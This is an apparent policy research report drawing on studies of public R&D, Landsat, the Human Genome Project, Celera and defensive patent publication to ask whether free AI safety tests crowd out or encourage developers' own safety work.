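Across countries, a 10% increase in public R&D money led companies in the same industry to spend about 5% more of their own the following year. For the French firms, the increase was 1.2%, which is barely distinguishable from zero. At average spending levels, an extra public dollar brought in about $6 of private R&D across countries, and an extra public euro brought in €0.85 in France. The $6 figure is high because companies pay for most R&D in the average industry, so even a small percentage increase in their spending is a lot of money. In US aerospace, where the government paid for almost half of company research, the same percentage estimate works out to 64 cents per public dollar.

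This study is good evidence against the idea that public money always crowds out private money, but weaker evidence about free tools. Its main estimate covers only public money that companies spent themselves, which can pay for laboratories, equipment and experience that they later use in their own projects. Moretti and colleagues also found no significant effect on company spending from public R&D money that went to universities and government laboratories. But they included that money only as a control and didn't isolate its effect in the same way, so this doesn't show that open research has no influence.

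Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government spent more on R&D in an industry, companies in the same industry in similar or nearby countries tended to spend more too. When foreign companies spent more, the effect on domestic companies' spending was zero or negative. The researchers suggest this difference may arise because governments require the firms they fund to publish, or because governments support more basic research. If publication is the reason, competitors respond to open research by doing more of their own. But the researchers didn't test that explanation, and they didn't use military budgets to isolate the effect of foreign spending.

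### Papers, people and inventions

Companies respond differently to different outputs of public research. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) examined scientific papers, people with PhDs and patented inventions separately. It measured how relevant each of these university outputs was to each US-listed company that did R&D between 1980 and 2015. To isolate causal effects, it used the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set research agencies' budgets. A change in a subcommittee's party make-up affects some agencies more than others, and so affects the companies that depend on those agencies' fields.

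The table shows how companies responded to an increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in each university output.

| University output | Company patents | Company scientific papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Patented inventions | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |

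Public research can crowd out private research when a university invention replaces one that a company would have made itself, because the company then also needs less of the research that leads up to inventions. PhD graduates, by contrast, can't replace a company's research programme but make it cheaper to run, so companies do more research when graduates are plentiful.

University inventions could also have helped companies by giving them something useful to buy. Arora and colleagues tested this and found that companies' profits fell when university inventions became more plentiful. They conclude that the inventions were more a source of competition for companies than a supply of useful technology, perhaps because start-ups brought the inventions to market.

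A free safety test doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, because it is finished, like an invention, but anyone can use it, like a paper. A university can license a patent exclusively to one start-up, while an open licence gives no newcomer that advantage. So the crowding out that comes from start-ups with exclusive rights probably wouldn't carry over to a free test. The rest would, because a developer has little reason to build a test it can download. To separate the effect of a finished product from the effect of ownership, a researcher needs similar material in both free and owned form. Heidi Williams found such material in her study of human genes sequenced by the company Celera.

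The averages also combine companies that respond differently. The 2026 journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, finds that university papers encourage more company research in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. The leading AI developers are at the frontier of their field and employ many people who can turn a paper into working code. Arora and colleagues name AI as an exception to the trend of large companies withdrawing from basic research. Companies produced 10% of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2004 and 30% in 2016. AI developers may therefore make more use of published safety methods than the average listed company makes of university science.

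The result for PhD graduates suggests that a funder might encourage more private safety work by training researchers than by releasing tools. The two can go together, since people who build a free tool at a university may later use it in a job at a developer. But a public institute that hires experienced researchers to build tools could leave fewer for companies and push up researchers' pay, as in Goolsbee's study. Two grants of the same size could therefore have opposite effects on companies' safety teams, depending on whether they train new researchers or hire existing ones.

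### When rivals get it too

Landsat is a NASA programme that maps the Earth from satellites. Its images can help a mining company decide where to look for gold, but the company still has to explore the site. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, studied how the release of these images affected gold discoveries. Technical failures and clouds left gaps in the coverage, so some regions got usable images later than others for reasons that had nothing to do with gold.

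In the later version, *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj estimates that the images nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries in a region. They also raised the market share of new entrants from about 10% to 25%.

Established companies lost market share but probably still found more gold. Suppose a region would have had ten discoveries without the images, one by an entrant and nine by established companies. If the total rises to almost 20 and market share is the share of discoveries, entrants with a quarter of the market make about five and established companies almost 15. The images helped entrants much more than established companies, presumably because established companies already had better information of their own.

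Landsat is the closest of these cases to an open safety tool because its public output was data that all competitors could use. It also shows that rivals' access doesn't have to cause crowding out. Companies still had to find the gold, but the images made it cheaper to decide where to search. A free map of every gold deposit, however, would have left them little to find.

Nagaraj counted discoveries rather than spending, so companies might have found more gold by exploring better places on the same budget. That would still be a success for a funder, just as a developer that finds twice as many faults with the same number of staff has improved its testing.

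Rivals' access matters more when a company has to give away its own work. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 scientific publications by companies and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. This supports the worry of Blomquist and colleagues that developers will invest less in safety advances they expect to have to share. The worry doesn't apply when a public institute releases a test it built itself, because no developer has paid for the test or lost a secret.

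Evidence on AI companies is thinner. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examines how researchers' work on language models changed after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. Research activity appears to have increased, and the result held up under several checks for false patterns. But the field was already growing quickly, and the study had no direct data on who used LLaMA. It is also unclear whether LLaMA led to additional research or just replaced older open models that researchers would have used instead. The study did not measure investment by Meta's competitors, so it can't show whether an open release crowds out private spending.

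*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues more broadly from the history of software that pressure from free alternatives kept the makers of closed software innovating. Microsoft first fought the free operating system Linux and later offered it on its own cloud service. Oracle, which sold a database system, bought the developer of MySQL, a popular free alternative. These examples show that companies can adapt, but they don't measure investment, and both involve companies that survived.

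Even if the claim is true, it applies to free products that customers might choose instead of paid ones. A free safety test doesn't compete with a language model, so it gives the model's developer no reason to improve the model to keep its customers. That pressure would fall instead on companies that sell safety tests.

### Inputs to what?

These studies suggest that the effect of public research depends on what work it leaves for companies to do. Companies that receive Landsat images still have to explore, and companies that read a published finding about a disease still have to develop the drug. In both cases the public output makes the remaining work more worthwhile, whereas a finished invention may leave no work to do.

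Testing software such as Inspect is mostly an input to private research, because a developer still has to choose or write the tests. A complete test for one dangerous ability is a substitute for the test the developer might have written, but it can also be an input to repairs. Suppose a developer planned to spend $1 million on a test and $1 million on fixing whatever it found. A free test that finds twice as many faults could eliminate the cost of testing and double the cost of repairs. Public money would then have replaced private spending on testing and drawn in more private spending on repairs, with the total unchanged.

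The repairs happen only if the developer thinks they are worth paying for, and here AI safety differs from all the industries above. A mining company wants to find gold because it can sell it, and a drug company wants a patent because it can earn money from the drug. A developer that finds a fault would have to pay to repair it, and has little financial reason to do so if the fault would mostly have harmed strangers.

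These studies count patents, scientific papers, research spending, scientists and gold discoveries, but none measures whether products became safer. They show that public work can lead to more private work of a kind that companies already want to do, so this evidence best supports releasing free safety tools where safety work is also profitable.

More private research could even be a bad sign. Over half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. In medicine, treatments for those other diseases are also welcome. But if a safety tool led a developer to do more research on making its models powerful, a study that measured R&D spending would count the tool as a success.

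A funder of AI safety research could adapt the NIH method to measure safety itself. It would keep the scores of all its applicants and compare the types of fault whose tests narrowly won funding with those whose tests narrowly missed it. If free tests make models safer, faults of the first type should become rarer in new models. It would be hard to measure both types in the same way across many models, including the faults whose tests went unfunded. The sample would also be small, and even the estimate by Azoulay and colleagues, which used 153,076 grants, was imprecise.

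## Did the daily release of human genome data change what private companies did?

A public consortium and a private company, Celera, sequenced the same human genes at about the same time. The consortium gave its results away and Celera sold its own, so researchers can compare free data with owned data.

Human DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters, and sequencing means reading their order. The Human Genome Project, which governments and a medical charity funded, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. By early 1996, about 99% of the genome was still unsequenced. That February, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to organise the work.

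### The 24-hour rule

Sequencing machines read short fragments of DNA, and software joins overlapping fragments into longer stretches called assemblies. Under the Bermuda Principles, which the meeting adopted, centres were to release assemblies as soon as possible. According to the wording reproduced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, some centres would make automatic daily releases of all assemblies longer than 1,000 letters. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately. The rules applied to all large human sequencing centres "funded for the public good" and were partly meant to stop those centres from gaining a privileged position over the data they produced.

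In April 1997, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of the NIH that funded sequencing, made the 24-hour deadline formal policy. It called on its large-scale grantees to release assemblies of at least 2,000 letters within 24 hours of producing them (NHGRI, 2003). Its earlier policy had allowed six months.

Funders could insist on rapid release because there were so few of them. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history that draws on interviews and meeting transcripts. Both made it a condition of their grants in 1996. The NIH couldn't forbid patents, because US law lets grant recipients own their inventions, but it told recipients that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor their patent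 filings.

Centres also had to release data to keep their place in the project. They claimed regions of the genome on a shared index, and from 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before.

Sequencing centres did not always release their data daily. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre in England, the world's largest sequencing centre and a leading advocate of daily release, released its unfinished data weekly. In 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the daily standard was partly aspirational, and that releasing data well before journal publication mattered more than the exact interval.

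### Why daily, and who objected

The practice came from research on the worm *C. elegans*. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis had shared their worm data long before publication, so that scattered laboratories could catch errors and avoid duplicating each other's work. They proposed the same approach for the human genome. Most of the discussion in Bermuda was about quality control and coordination.

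Quality was also the main objection to daily release. Maynard Olson, a prominent geneticist who boycotted the meeting, said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether its machine was running properly.

Another motive was concern about patents. In 1991 the NIH had applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and several companies followed. Daily release made such patents much harder to get by turning raw sequence into prior art. Merck, a drug company, had already paid for a free database of gene fragments, partly for this reason. But most people at the meeting didn't oppose gene patents in general. They expected free raw data to lead to more patents on later inventions such as drugs and diagnostic tests.

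That was easier to say in the United States, where inventors had a year after publication to apply for a patent. In most other countries publication ended the right to apply, so daily release threatened patents even on genes that scientists understood well. Three governments had to make exceptions to their own policies:

- Germany's research ministry had invited eight drug and chemical companies to see its genome data early. Researchers could keep results confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months before the public saw anything. In March 1997 US officials warned the ministry that a programme with such restrictions would not really be part of the Human Genome Project. By 1998 the ministry had exempted its human sequencing laboratories.
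- A Japanese government agency reviewed finished sequence before releasing it, which could delay it by up to six months. It never adopted the Bermuda Principles formally, but it let its scientists comply under an unwritten agreement.
- France's national sequencing centre released its own human data daily but couldn't promise the same for joint projects with other French laboratories. None of those projects involved the human genome at the time.

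The German ministry later found no patents that it could trace to the companies' early access. The arrangement for human sequence ended too soon to be a fair test, so this is only weak evidence that early access was worth little.

All this pressure worked on people who wanted grants or membership of the project. A company that wanted neither could ignore it.

### Celera's head start

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist who had publicly opposed imposing daily release on every laboratory, announced a private company called Celera Genomics. It would sequence the human genome within three years, at much lower cost than the public project. Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes that looked useful for making drugs, but it also promised to release data every three months. When critics complained that this fell short of the Bermuda standard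 of daily release, Venter replied that Celera was a company and didn't have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in Kabata and Thaldar, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, 2023). Celera never made the quarterly releases.

Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, suggests that Celera promised free access because it needed scientific credibility. Other scientists were unlikely to believe that a company had sequenced the genome if they couldn't check the data, and the talented researchers Celera wanted to hire cared about recognition. The public project's openness may have made secrecy look worse, but it didn't give anyone the power to make Celera keep its promise.

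Celera could download everything the public project produced. Eisenberg points out that in a race to collect information, a competitor that keeps its data secret always knows at least as much as one that publishes. For example, if a university and a company have each sequenced a different part of the same gene and the university publishes its part, the company can complete the sequence and apply for a patent that it couldn't have sought before. Eisenberg concludes that prompt release helped the public project's private rivals and may have strengthened their patent positions.

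How much the daily release helped Celera is disputed. When the two sides published separate drafts of the genome in February 2001, Sulston said that Celera couldn't have produced its version without the public data. Venter denied this and said that 3% to 5% of the public map was "completely misassembled", as the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reported at the time. Maxson Jones and colleagues state that Celera's assembly did rely on public sequence, but scientists on the two sides kept arguing in print until 2003 about how important it was.

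Between 2001 and 2003, Celera used contracts to protect the genes that only it had sequenced. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) describes the terms. Anyone could view the data online or order a free DVD after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Academics could use the data in published research, but a company that wanted to turn it into a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

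Companies paid for Celera's data even though everyone apparently knew the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003. Venter said Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up because they didn't want to wait. Subscribers also got annotations and analysis software that the free version lacked. The prospect of free data therefore didn't stop Celera from selling its own, but it limited what Celera could sell to about two years' head start and some extra services.

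Celera stopped sequencing the human genome after it published its draft. By 2003 the public project had covered every gene in that draft, and Celera eventually became a healthcare company that developed and made gene-based products. Free data must have made subscriptions to Celera's data harder to sell, but that probably wasn't the only reason for the change, since Celera had planned from the start to do its own product research.

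The race didn't produce many patents either. Venter received only 15 DNA patents from human genome sequencing, most of them from an earlier job. Daily release under the Bermuda Principles may have prevented others, but the US patent office also revised its guidelines for genetic inventions between 1999 and 2001, so it is hard to say how much daily release contributed.

In March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair issued a joint statement in favour of free access to raw genome data. The statement also supported patents on gene-based inventions, but investors thought it opposed all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index had its second-largest daily loss up to that time.

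### The public project speeds up

Celera also changed what the public project did. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project's leaders concentrated the sequencing in five centres and bought the same new machines Celera was using. They moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. Williams notes that many observers attribute this acceleration to Celera. Some of it might have happened anyway, because Sulston and Waterston had argued before Celera existed that they could finish ahead of 2005.

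The public project could also have lost its funding. Critics asked why taxpayers should pay to sequence the genome if a company, Celera, was going to do it sooner and at its own expense. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, answered that Celera's managers or shareholders might later decide to stop giving data away. The committee accepted that both efforts should continue. A private company had nearly displaced a public programme, the reverse of crowding out, but the programme's commitment to open data helped to save it.

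### What two years of restrictions cost

Celera's contracts let Williams measure how research changes when a company briefly restricts useful data. Her data cover 27,882 human genes. Celera held 1,682 of them, about 6%, until the public project sequenced them in 2002 or 2003. The table compares these with the 2,851 other genes that became public in 2001, the year Celera disclosed its draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
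|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, scientists would have produced about 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests.

However, Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Some public laboratories had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left fewer for Celera. Scientists had already published less about Celera's genes before 2001. When Williams adjusts for those earlier publications, the gap in later publications shrinks from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

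She used two further tests to address this problem more directly. One follows each gene over time, so that a gene's own importance can't explain the result. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a drop equal to 45% of the average for all genes. Publications rose in the first year of free access and stayed higher. If researchers had just been saving up papers until the restrictions ended, the rise would have faded.

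The other test compares Celera's genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003. Earlier publications don't predict which genes were sequenced later, so the order looks close to random. Scientists soon published as many new papers per year on the genes sequenced in 2003 as on the rest, but they still knew less about what those genes do in 2009, when the data end. The results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restrictions and not making it up later.

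Williams puts the overall loss in research and product development at roughly 20% to 30%. The total loss was smaller if scientists who avoided Celera's genes studied other genes instead, as they may have done. The figures cover more than company behaviour, because academic medical centres offer some of the diagnostic tests. The race may also have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, so the figures don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera.

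The study compares free data with restricted data, so it doesn't show whether daily release was better than monthly release. If a year's delay set research back by about a year, a delay of a few weeks would probably have made little difference.

Williams suggests several reasons why companies with a good idea for a test often didn't buy a licence from Celera. Companies usually negotiated after they had paid for their research, when Celera could demand more. They also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and could have copied it. Even academics, who could use the data for free, found the terms confusing. One told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

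### Contracts and patents

Gene patents seem to have done much less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The paper uses two methods to account for this difference, and both suggest that gene patents had no important effect on later innovation on average.

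The most likely explanation for the difference is that patents make inventions public. An applicant has to describe the invention, and most countries publish applications 18 months after filing, so other scientists can read a patented sequence and work with it. Owners also don't always enforce their patents against researchers. Celera's contracts, by contrast, required users to accept its terms before they could see the data. If this explanation is right, a funder who wants people to build on a safety tool should worry more about giving them access to it than about whether somebody might patent it.

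### Duties without penalties

Open release also caused trouble among scientists, because those who produced the data wanted to publish the first full analysis of it, and anyone could now publish one before them. In 2000 the NHGRI began to require weekly release of raw machine readings but allowed producers to reserve the first publication of a whole-genome analysis. By 2002 scientists were arguing about whether any such restriction was acceptable. Celera's use of public data had added to the tension.

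The Wellcome Trust brought the different sides together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. They agreed to extend the Bermuda Principles to all kinds of sequence data. They also agreed that producers would release data early and without restrictions, users would credit the producers and respect their interest in publishing their own analysis, and funders would support the databases and other work that rapid release depends on. The NHGRI then proposed to drop its restriction, accepting that occasional bad behaviour by users was "a necessary risk" of open release.

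The agreement also covered "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create something for other scientists to use. An early example was HapMap, a catalogue of common human genetic variants. A public safety dataset or a shared set of tests for AI models would fit the definition well.

But the agreement relied on peer pressure, and the users' duties were mostly about giving credit. Credit matters much more to academics, whose careers depend on it, than to companies. An AI developer could meet every one of these duties by citing a free test in a report, without publishing its score or fixing any faults.

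### Sequence data and safety tests

Free genome data affected companies that sold sequence differently from companies that used it. It shortened the time Celera could charge for exclusive access, but it also gave Celera data for its own product. Researchers and diagnostic laboratories did more with genes once the restrictions on those genes ended.

Celera sold sequence data, so free data directly threatened its revenue and weakened its database business. A free safety test threatens the revenue of companies that sell tests, but not of AI developers, the companies that funders of safety tools most want to influence.

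On the other hand, helping a private company is less of a problem with safety tools. The public project was racing Celera and didn't want to supply it. A public institute that releases a test wants developers to use it, and a developer that combines the free test with its own private ones should have better testing. Eisenberg's point about secrecy still applies, though, because the developer learns everything the institute knows without sharing its private tests or their results.

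The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could make their grantees publish quickly under the Bermuda Principles, and they even pushed foreign governments to change course, because those groups wanted something from them. They had no such leverage over Celera. A funder of safety tools can likewise require grantees to release their work, but it can't make a developer run the tests unless the developer needs its money or cooperation.

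When sequencing centres published genome data early, other scientists could find mistakes in it, and publication didn't change the genome itself. A safety test, however, can become less accurate after release, because its questions may end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test.

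## Can publishing a method first stop a company from owning or hiding it?

Genome data was released daily partly to stop anyone from patenting raw sequence. Companies use the same tactic, called defensive publication, against each other, and a funder of AI safety tools could use it too. But this helps only if patents keep developers from using each other's safety methods, and secrecy may be the bigger obstacle.

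### How a publication blocks a patent

Suppose a public institute publishes a report on 1 March describing a way to detect when a model is lying. A company that invented the same method independently applies for a European patent on 1 June. To be patented, an invention must be new and involve an inventive step, meaning that it wouldn't have been obvious to a skilled person who knew everything made public before the filing date. Because of the report, the company's method is no longer new. If the company's version differs slightly from the institute's, it may be new but still obvious.

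Almost any kind of publication can count as prior art. *Defensive Publishing* (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008) describes a European ruling that an insert in a small-ads newspaper from the suburbs of Copenhagen was enough. *Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) explains that US courts ask whether interested members of the public could have found the document. One court accepted a doctoral thesis that a German library had indexed, while another rejected a thesis that a library had catalogued but not indexed.

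The publication also has to contain enough detail for a skilled person to make the invention. A report that only suggested lie detection might be possible wouldn't meet this test. Someone must also be able to prove the publication date. Web pages are easy to alter, so some companies pay specialist publishers that print a paper copy and have a notary confirm the date. A funder that wants a safety tool to serve as prior art should publish a full written description with a reliable date, not just announce the results.

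If the patent examiner misses the report, anyone can point it out while the application is pending, or formally oppose the patent within nine months after it is granted. After that, a company can still use the report to challenge the patent in court, including as a defence if the owner sues.

There is some evidence that publishing a method first can stop a company from owning it. *Corporate Science in the Patent System* shows that, in semiconductors, companies' scientific papers count against European patent applications significantly more than other prior art does.

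### Publishing to spoil a rival's patent

A company can block a rival's patent without having a complete invention of its own. In one of Parchomovsky's examples, company A has designed a computer chip that is 10% faster than the best one available, which is enough of an advance for a patent. Company B's design is only 5% faster, which is not enough. But if B publishes its design, A's chip may no longer be a big enough improvement to qualify.

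Parchomovsky models this as a dice game. Two drug companies each pay $1 to roll a die that has a 1 on three faces and a 4 on the other three, and they can pay another $1 for a second roll. The numbers represent progress beyond the prior art. A patent requires a total of at least 6, so a company has to roll two 4s. The patent is worth $20 to its owner and leaves the rival with nothing. Publishing raises the prior art by the publisher's own total. If a company with a total of 5 publishes, a rival with 8 is only 3 ahead of the prior art and can't get a patent. The two companies then share the market and make $8 each.

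Suppose one company rolls a 4 first and the other rolls a 1. The second company can no longer reach 6, so without the option to publish it would quit. But a second roll gives it a one-in-four chance of reaching 5 while its rival reaches 8. It could then block the patent and earn $8, so the roll is worth $2 on average and costs $1. The second company therefore stays in the race just for the chance to block the patent, and the leader's expected winnings fall from $10 to $7.

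A company that is behind may only need to threaten to publish. The leader could offer it a cheap licence in return for not publishing, so it would lose less if the leader won the race. Baker and Lichtman, writing with Kate Kraus in 2000, also consider such deals, and show that a company that is behind gains from publishing only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader. A leader may also publish, to reduce what its rival could win and persuade the rival to quit.

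Publishing can also prolong a patent race, as in several models that Henkel and Pangerl summarise, including one by Baker and Mezzetti. Suppose the leader is 90% of the way to a patentable invention and its rival is 50% of the way. If the rival publishes everything it knows, that knowledge becomes prior art and no longer counts towards a patent, so the leader is only 40% of the way to one. The leader then needs more time, which gives the rival another chance to win.

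When Parchomovsky wrote, US law still gave priority to the first company to invent something. A company could sometimes get a patent even after a rival had published, if it had made the invention earlier. Since 2013 the United States has mostly gone by filing dates, as Europe does, so a rival's publication is now more likely to stop a company that hasn't filed yet from getting a patent.

### What companies do in practice

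Henkel and Pangerl asked patent professionals, mostly at large German companies, about the race theory in 2005 and 2006. None of them knew of a real case, and 26 of the 36 who gave an opinion dismissed the idea. Their most common objection was that a company rarely knows how far its competitors have got. Several also said a company with a half-finished invention would just patent it.

But defensive publication for other reasons was common. Of the 37 companies in the study, 26 did it at least occasionally. Among the companies that gave figures, the median published between 6% and 10% of its inventions this way, and the highest figure was 35%. Henkel and Pangerl didn't choose a representative sample, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

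The interviewees most often said that they wanted to stop others from getting a patent, or that they weren't sure they could get one themselves. Henkel and Pangerl explain the choice by comparing the expected value of three options:

- Patent: *E*·*p*·*q* + *F* − *C*ₚₐₜ − *S*
- Publish: *F*·*r* − *C*ₚᵤᵦ − *S*
- Keep secret: *E*·(1 − *d*) + *F*·(1 − *d*·*a*·*p*·*q*)

*E* is the value of being the only company that can use the invention, and *F* is the value of being free to use it at all. *C*ₚₐₜ and *C*ₚᵤᵦ are the costs of patenting and publishing, and *S* is the cost of letting competitors learn about the invention. The other letters are probabilities: that the patent office grants a patent (*p*), that the owner can enforce it (*q*), that a court accepts the publication as prior art (*r*), that somebody else makes the same invention (*d*), and that they apply to patent it (*a*).

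For example, suppose that *F* is €100,000, *E* is €30,000, and revealing the invention costs €8,000. A patent costs €20,000 and a publication €2,000. The chance that somebody else makes the same invention is 80%, and all other probabilities except *p* are 100%. The table shows the value of each option in thousands of euros.

| Chance that the office grants a patent | Patent | Publish | Keep secret |
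|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 90 | 106 |
| 50% | 87 | 90 | 66 |
| 100% | 102 | 90 | 26 |

Publishing is a company's best option when it might fail to patent an invention but a competitor might succeed. If nobody can patent the invention, the company can safely keep it secret, and if a patent is certain, the company should get it before someone else does. Uncertainty about what can be patented is common in software. Johnson (2014), in *Defensive publishing by a leading firm*, presents data suggesting that defensive publication has become more common, especially because companies fear bad patents on software and business methods.

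Some companies want the legal protection of prior art without helping others learn the method, so they publish it where few people will look. Two in the study posted inventions on a notice board at the factory gate. An interviewee at the European Patent Office recalled a former employer publishing in an unsuitable journal in Kyrgyz so that nobody would find the article.

### IBM's bulletin

From 1958 to 1998 IBM published the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a journal of inventions it had chosen not to patent. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, trace the journal to IBM's 1956 settlement of a US government antitrust case, in which IBM agreed to license its patents to anyone who applied. The settlement made patents worth much less to IBM, but it still needed to stop others from patenting what its researchers invented.

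In 1958 IBM published 119 inventions in the bulletin and filed 378 for patents. By 1967 it was publishing 72% of the inventions its researchers reported. The number published each year reached 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only about one invention in five. The company's internal rewards encouraged this, since researchers earned three points towards promotion milestones for a patent, one for a disclosure in the bulletin and none for a scientific paper.

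IBM then set up a team to patent more inventions, rewarded researchers whose patents earned money, and wound down the bulletin. Its licensing income rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion in 2000. Competition authorities had also relaxed enforcement by then, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of the new management. But *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2014) found a similar pattern at Xerox, which patented less in the technologies affected by a 1975 settlement.

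IBM's openness therefore seems to have depended on how much the company could earn from owning its inventions. An AI developer that publishes safety methods today might likewise stop if exclusive methods became valuable, for example because customers started paying much more for safer models.

### Merck pays for a public gene index

If the NIH and others had obtained the patents they sought on gene fragments, a drug company developing a treatment might have needed licences from many owners. Merck was several years behind competitors such as SmithKline Beecham in gene research. In 1994, the trade newspaper BioWorld reported that SmithKline Beecham's partner, Human Genome Sciences, had data on at least 30,000 genes. The two companies planned to show the data to academics but wanted the option to license any patentable discoveries.

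In September 1994 Merck announced that it would pay Washington University in St Louis to sequence gene fragments and put them in a public database without restrictions. The project, which became the Merck Gene Index, cost Merck several million dollars, according to *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004). BioWorld reported that by autumn 1996 the project had released 366,592 fragments from about 50,000 genes and produced over three quarters of the human gene sequences in public databases.

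Merck's competitors could use all of this for free, but Merck was willing to pay because it sold drugs, and gene sequences were only an input to them. Eisenberg adds that free data may benefit a drug company because academics can then do more of the early research at public expense.

The project had little effect at first on companies that sold gene data. In *Merck's move met with disdain* (BioCentury, 1994), they said it was unlikely to damage their patent positions much. Two years later Incyte, one of the largest, had ten drug companies subscribing to its database.

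The effect on patents is less clear. Eisenberg thought in 2000 that publishing fragments probably wouldn't prevent patents on the complete genes, and Merges wrote in 2004 that the index had helped reduce the threat from patents on fragments. Both could be right, because getting from a published fragment to a description of the whole gene and its function may still take a lot of work.

### The SNP Consortium files first and publishes later

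The next threat was patents on single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single letter. Some SNPs are associated with disease. A French company, Genset, was reportedly applying for patents on SNPs, and a researcher studying one gene might have needed a licence for every patented SNP in it.

In April 1999 ten drug companies formed the SNP Consortium to put 300,000 SNPs in the public domain. The Wellcome Trust was also a member, and IBM and Motorola were listed as members by 2000. The members contributed at least $45 million between them, and the consortium eventually released 1.8 million SNPs.

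The consortium delayed publishing its discoveries, unlike the genome centres that followed the Bermuda Principles, because it worried that a competitor could map a newly published SNP's position in the genome and patent the result. So it filed a patent application on each SNP as soon as possible, then spent about three months mapping the SNP before releasing it. It planned to convert the application later into a statutory invention registration, a US document that was published like a patent but didn't let its owner stop others from using the invention. The registration counted as prior art from the original filing date, before the public had seen it.

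Eisenberg points out another advantage of the secrecy, which was that while it lasted, competitors couldn't tell which SNPs the consortium had already found and which were still worth patenting. The disadvantage was that researchers who needed a SNP immediately could get it only from private collections.

Congress has since abolished these registrations, but an applicant can get much the same result by filing an ordinary patent application and abandoning it after the patent office publishes it. Eleven of the companies in Henkel and Pangerl's study did this, and in Germany the filing fee was only €50. A safety institute could do the same if it wanted a few months to check a method for possible misuse before releasing it.

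The consortium's members also expected to need regulators' approval for drugs that suited only patients with certain genes. They hoped approval would be easier to get if the genetic tests used public SNPs, which other scientists could check. AI developers might support public safety tests for the same reason, if regulators trusted those tests more than private ones.

### Patents or secrecy in AI safety?

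Merck and the consortium's members were responding to patents that others were already seeking. It is unclear how many safety methods AI developers have patented, or whether any would enforce such patents. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and its competitors build on that design anyway.

A company that doesn't build AI could also patent a common testing technique and demand fees from everyone who uses it. Developers usually deter patent lawsuits from each other by threatening to sue back, but that doesn't work against a company with no products. A well-documented open release is an inexpensive way to guard against such patents.

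Secrecy is easier to find. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, collects accounts from current and former staff at three developers:

- **OpenAI.** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work on existential risk is published. Another former employee, Steven Adler, reported pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risks.
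- **Google DeepMind.** The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing.
- **Anthropic.** A senior researcher said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the work of writing it.

These are a few people's impressions, and some may be out of date. According to the post, most unpublished safety work stays unpublished for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Developers may also have good reasons to withhold a result, such as when it would help people bypass a model's safeguards or help competitors build more capable models.

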